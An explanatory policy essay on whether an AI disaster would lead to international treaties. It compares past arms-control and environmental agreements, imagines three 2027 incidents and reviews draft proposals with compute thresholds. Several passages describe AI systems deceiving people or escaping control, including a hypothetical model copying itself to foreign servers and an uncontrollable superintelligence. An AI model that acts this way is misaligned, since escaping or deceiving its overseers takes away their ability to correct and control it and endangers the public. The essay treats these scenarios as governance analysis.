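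*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more pessimistically that a clear warning "may never come". It expects weak AI systems' attempts to deceive people or escape to look like laboratory curiosities, and slightly more competent attempts to seem like old news, until one succeeds and it is too late. It adds that a disaster people survive would probably involve a system far less capable than the ones the book is about. If a terrorist used AI to make a germ weapon, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

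Yudkowsky and Soares point to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts had warned about laboratory leaks before COVID-19, and many thought a leak might have caused the pandemic, yet the research continued largely unrestricted. Yudkowsky and Soares also recall that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some American officials already wanted to overthrow. People who already have a plan can therefore use a shock to carry it out, including people with a plan for restricting AI.

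The history of germ weapons both supports and complicates their argument. The anthrax letters of 2001 did not change the American government's position on inspections. But misreading an accident can also help produce a treaty. Nerve gas, a chemical weapon, killed the sheep in Utah, yet the accident helped end the American biological programme and so helped bring about the germ weapons ban.

### Five conditions for a response

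The case for preparation rests on a comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. On this view a shocking event tends to produce an international agreement when five conditions already hold:

- An existing institution has the experts, the lawyers and enough trust among rival governments to call a meeting and produce a draft.
- Everyone can see what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders, so that several governments have a stake.
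- Political interests are aligned, or at least rivalry and lobbying are too weak to block a deal.
- Somebody has a workable solution ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, and states adopted two conventions within five months. COVID-19 met some of them, but governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus and vaccines.

Treaties on other subjects show that several of these conditions are not necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they agreed on what had caused the ozone hole. The landmine ban took little more than a year to negotiate, although mines mostly injured people inside the countries where armies had laid them. Governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had confirmed an injury from one in battle. A ready solution does not guarantee an agreement. In 2001 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had an almost complete draft protocol but did not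 adopt it. After Fukushima, governments had the IAEA, a known cause and a Swiss proposal for stricter reactor rules, but they could not agree to adopt the proposal.

Political alignment is the one condition that seems to matter nearly every time. But this is nearly circular, since it amounts to little more than states agreeing when they are willing to agree. It becomes useful only if someone estimates beforehand what each government would have to give up. For AI, that estimate is currently discouraging. Segerie reports in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that France persuaded the UN Security Council to treat loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace. France also wants governance like that of nuclear technology after 1945. The American position is close to the opposite, and most of the leading companies are American.

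### Three imagined events

Suppose one of three things happens in 2027. In the first, an AI agent running on an American company's servers shuts down power grids in several countries for a week. In the second, a terrorist uses AI to help make a virus that kills a million people. In the third, a company finds that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers abroad, and engineers delete the copies before they do any damage.

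| Condition | Power cuts | Outbreak | Escape without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | UN panel and national safety institutes, but nothing like the IAEA | WHO for the disease, nobody for the AI | As for the power cuts |
| Clear attribution | Probable, if the company kept records | Unlikely | Clear to the company, but outsiders depend on it |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Yes | No |
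| Political alignment | Partial | Weak | Weak, unless leaders are badly frightened |
| Ready solution | Alerts and shutdown rules | Health measures, with less on AI | A ban on self-replication, on paper |
| Likely result | Short treaty on alerts and assistance | New health rules, slowly | Voluntary promises |

The power cuts come closest to Chernobyl. Angry neighbouring countries would have a clear claim as victims, and governments would give up little by accepting a duty to warn them. Governments could adapt the 1986 conventions and add the Paris Call's promise to build shutdown mechanisms. They would still argue about blame, because the company might say that a customer had misused the agent or that a foreign government had hijacked it. The size of the power cuts would also matter. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and no treaty on power grids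 resulted.

The outbreak does far more harm but would probably lead to weaker AI rules. Investigators might never establish where the virus came from, as with COVID-19. Even if they did, they would have to show that the AI made a real difference. That would be hard if the terrorist had split the work among several accounts, or used a downloaded model that left no records with any company. Meanwhile, doctors would be using AI to design vaccines, which would make a campaign against AI hard to sustain. Governments would turn to the WHO and the stalled talks on a pathogen-sharing annex, since those talks already exist.

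The Hugging Face break-in is a real event comparable to the escaped model, and it led to a sentence about hacking in a voluntary accord. An escape that harmed nobody would give governments even less reason to act. The best argument for expecting more is the Cuban missile crisis, which also ended without the feared disaster and was followed within a year by a hotline and a test ban. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had personally come close to nuclear war. An escape would have that effect only if presidents believed the next one could kill millions, and they would have to rely on the company's account of what had happened.

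### Probable terms before and after a disaster

These predictions assume that relations between the United States and China stay roughly as they are. Each rests on a few cases.

| Feature | Agreed before a disaster | Agreed after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A narrow ban on something the powers can spare, or a broad framework with few duties | Whatever gap the event exposed |
| Precision | Fairly exact for a narrow ban, low for a framework | Broad wording for the ban, clearer duties to report |
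| Verification | Reports, if anything | Reports and alerts, rarely inspectors |
| Exit | Three to twelve months' notice | About the same |

The safest prediction is about scope. Before any disaster, states gave up bombs in orbit and blinding lasers because they had other ways to achieve the same things. The closest AI equivalent is a rule that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024. The alternative is a framework like the ozone convention, and the Council of Europe has written one for AI. After a disaster, drafters tend to repair the particular failure, as they did when they replaced the ban on gas projectiles with a ban on gas released by any device. A treaty written after the imagined power cuts would therefore cover agents that can reach critical infrastructure, and might ignore models that help people make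 viruses.

It is harder to predict how precise an AI agreement would be. In 1899 delegates banned projectiles that spread poison gas, a weapon they had never seen, and their wording did not cover the gas released from cylinders in 1915. Negotiators who draft an AI agreement before a disaster risk a similar gap if they name a specific technique. Those who draft one afterward will probably choose general language, as the drafters of the 2005 health regulations did, unless specialists have already spent years on lists and definitions, as they had for chemical weapons.

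The historical record gives little reason to expect an AI treaty to bring in inspectors soon after a disaster, though many people would. Inspectors for missiles and chemical weapons came with the end of the Cold War, not straight after a disaster. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into American and Chinese data centres soon after an accident, while the two governments were still hostile, would be good evidence against this prediction.

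Predictions about exit terms are the least certain. Treaties on the same subject do not show that governments accept longer commitments after a disaster, although theory suggests they should.

### Proposals that already contain numbers

Several groups have written exact rules without waiting for diplomats. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

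The draft also requires owners to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. Someone who hid one group of chips at this limit would have to run it continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and break the main rule, but would pass the reporting threshold in about a week.

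On most of the six features, this would be one of the strongest treaties ever written. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, and a majority of a 15-member council could send them to a suspected site within 24 hours. The agency's head could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, and a council majority could then keep the change, a faster process than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause. A state could withdraw on a year's notice but would first have to give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb facilities in any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined.

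Governments would find the last two provisions very hard to accept. A state that leaves a treaty because its supreme interests are at risk is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers when it leaves. The draft justifies attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A treaty also cannot normally take away the rights of states that never joined it. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, and the draft similarly denies chips to states that do not join.

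The computing limit also has critics. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed similar proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, which shows how widely the proposals disagree about where the danger begins. The draft's annotations describe its numbers as guesses. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, but this observed pattern could change. A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under the limit in three years. Some researchers therefore want to revise thresholds every couple of months. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a limit that triggers audits instead of a ban, with a network of national safety institutes able to pause a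 project if the risks prove unacceptable.

The draft tries to close this gap by banning research that makes AI more efficient. Scher (2025), who helped write a version of the treaty, concedes in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that checking such a ban looks hard. He is more confident about monitoring hardware. A data centre with 50,000 H100 chips uses about as much power as 50,000 homes, which makes it easy to spot, though small groups of chips are much harder to find. He also estimates that about three factories make the main component of all advanced AI chips.

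A precise limit can redirect a competition instead of ending it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by weight and gun size, and navies began to compete in cruisers, which it restricted less. Companies facing a limit on computing could similarly put their effort into better data and methods.

Most proposals leave open when the limits should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the computing limit. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could add two years or let the agreement lapse. Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the 1985 ozone convention. That convention postponed the limits, whereas his agreement would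 apply limits at once and postpone the rules for relaxing them.

Finke compares possible conditions for lifting limits on AI by how accurately they track danger, how easy they are to check, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties used them. A fixed date is easy to check and has good precedents, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would track danger far more accurately, but has little precedent. A period without accidents could be manipulated, since someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. It also proves little about safety, because systems kept weak by the limits may behave well when stronger ones would not.

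Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice, a figure based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the agreement began to build one, the parties would have time to respond. The scheme's weakness is that it ends after five years. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend those years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. Even so, his scheme is closer than the superintelligence draft to what governments have accepted under uncertainty. Koremenos's research suggests that states will want a short term and an easy exit when they cannot tell how burdensome a rule will be.

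### Where the comparison with past treaties weakens

The most obvious difference between AI and the earlier cases is how fast the technology changes. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, but the damage grew slowly enough for that delay to be tolerable. The chemical weapons negotiations took more than twenty. AI models change substantially within months, so a framework convention followed by a protocol could regulate systems that nobody uses any more. Governments can sometimes agree quickly, as they did after Chernobyl, but that agreement was about reporting nuclear accidents, and limits on profitable technologies have taken longer.

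Chesterman considers the power of private companies the greater obstacle. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas a few firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast and with what safeguards. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to follow human rights law but only "call on" technology companies to respect it. Guterres told the Security Council in November that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua.

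Treaties have controlled private firms before. The Montreal Protocol made DuPont stop producing CFCs, and chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial plants. States also control things that AI firms need, as American restrictions on chip exports show. The difference is that AI companies stand to lose more. CFCs brought in half a per cent of Hoechst's turnover, while frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when states negotiated the protocol, and guesses that the AI industry is some thirty times larger.

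Companies may also hold the evidence about what caused an accident. Outsiders could measure the fallout from Chernobyl and the CFCs from secret factories, but a misbehaving model releases nothing into the air for them to measure. Australia did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months. A duty to report incidents and keep records would therefore matter more for AI than it did for ozone, and governments could adopt one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

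The most serious difference between AI and the historical cases is that an AI disaster might leave no survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaved, and an uncontrollable superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. If so, treaties written after a disaster are misleading precedents, because those disasters left people alive to negotiate. Whether the danger is real remains in dispute, and counting past treaties cannot settle the question.

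Nuclear war is the closest historical parallel. The superpowers limited tests and missiles without first fighting one, and in the 1980s they accepted inspectors. They did so partly because they had seen what a single bomb did to Hiroshima, and because neither government thought it could win such a war without intolerable losses. Scher thinks superintelligence is different, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence its makers could not control would kill them too. If he is right, the usual division between winners and losers, which has stalled other treaties, would not arise. But governments would first have to believe this, and those that expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength have a strong reason to doubt it.
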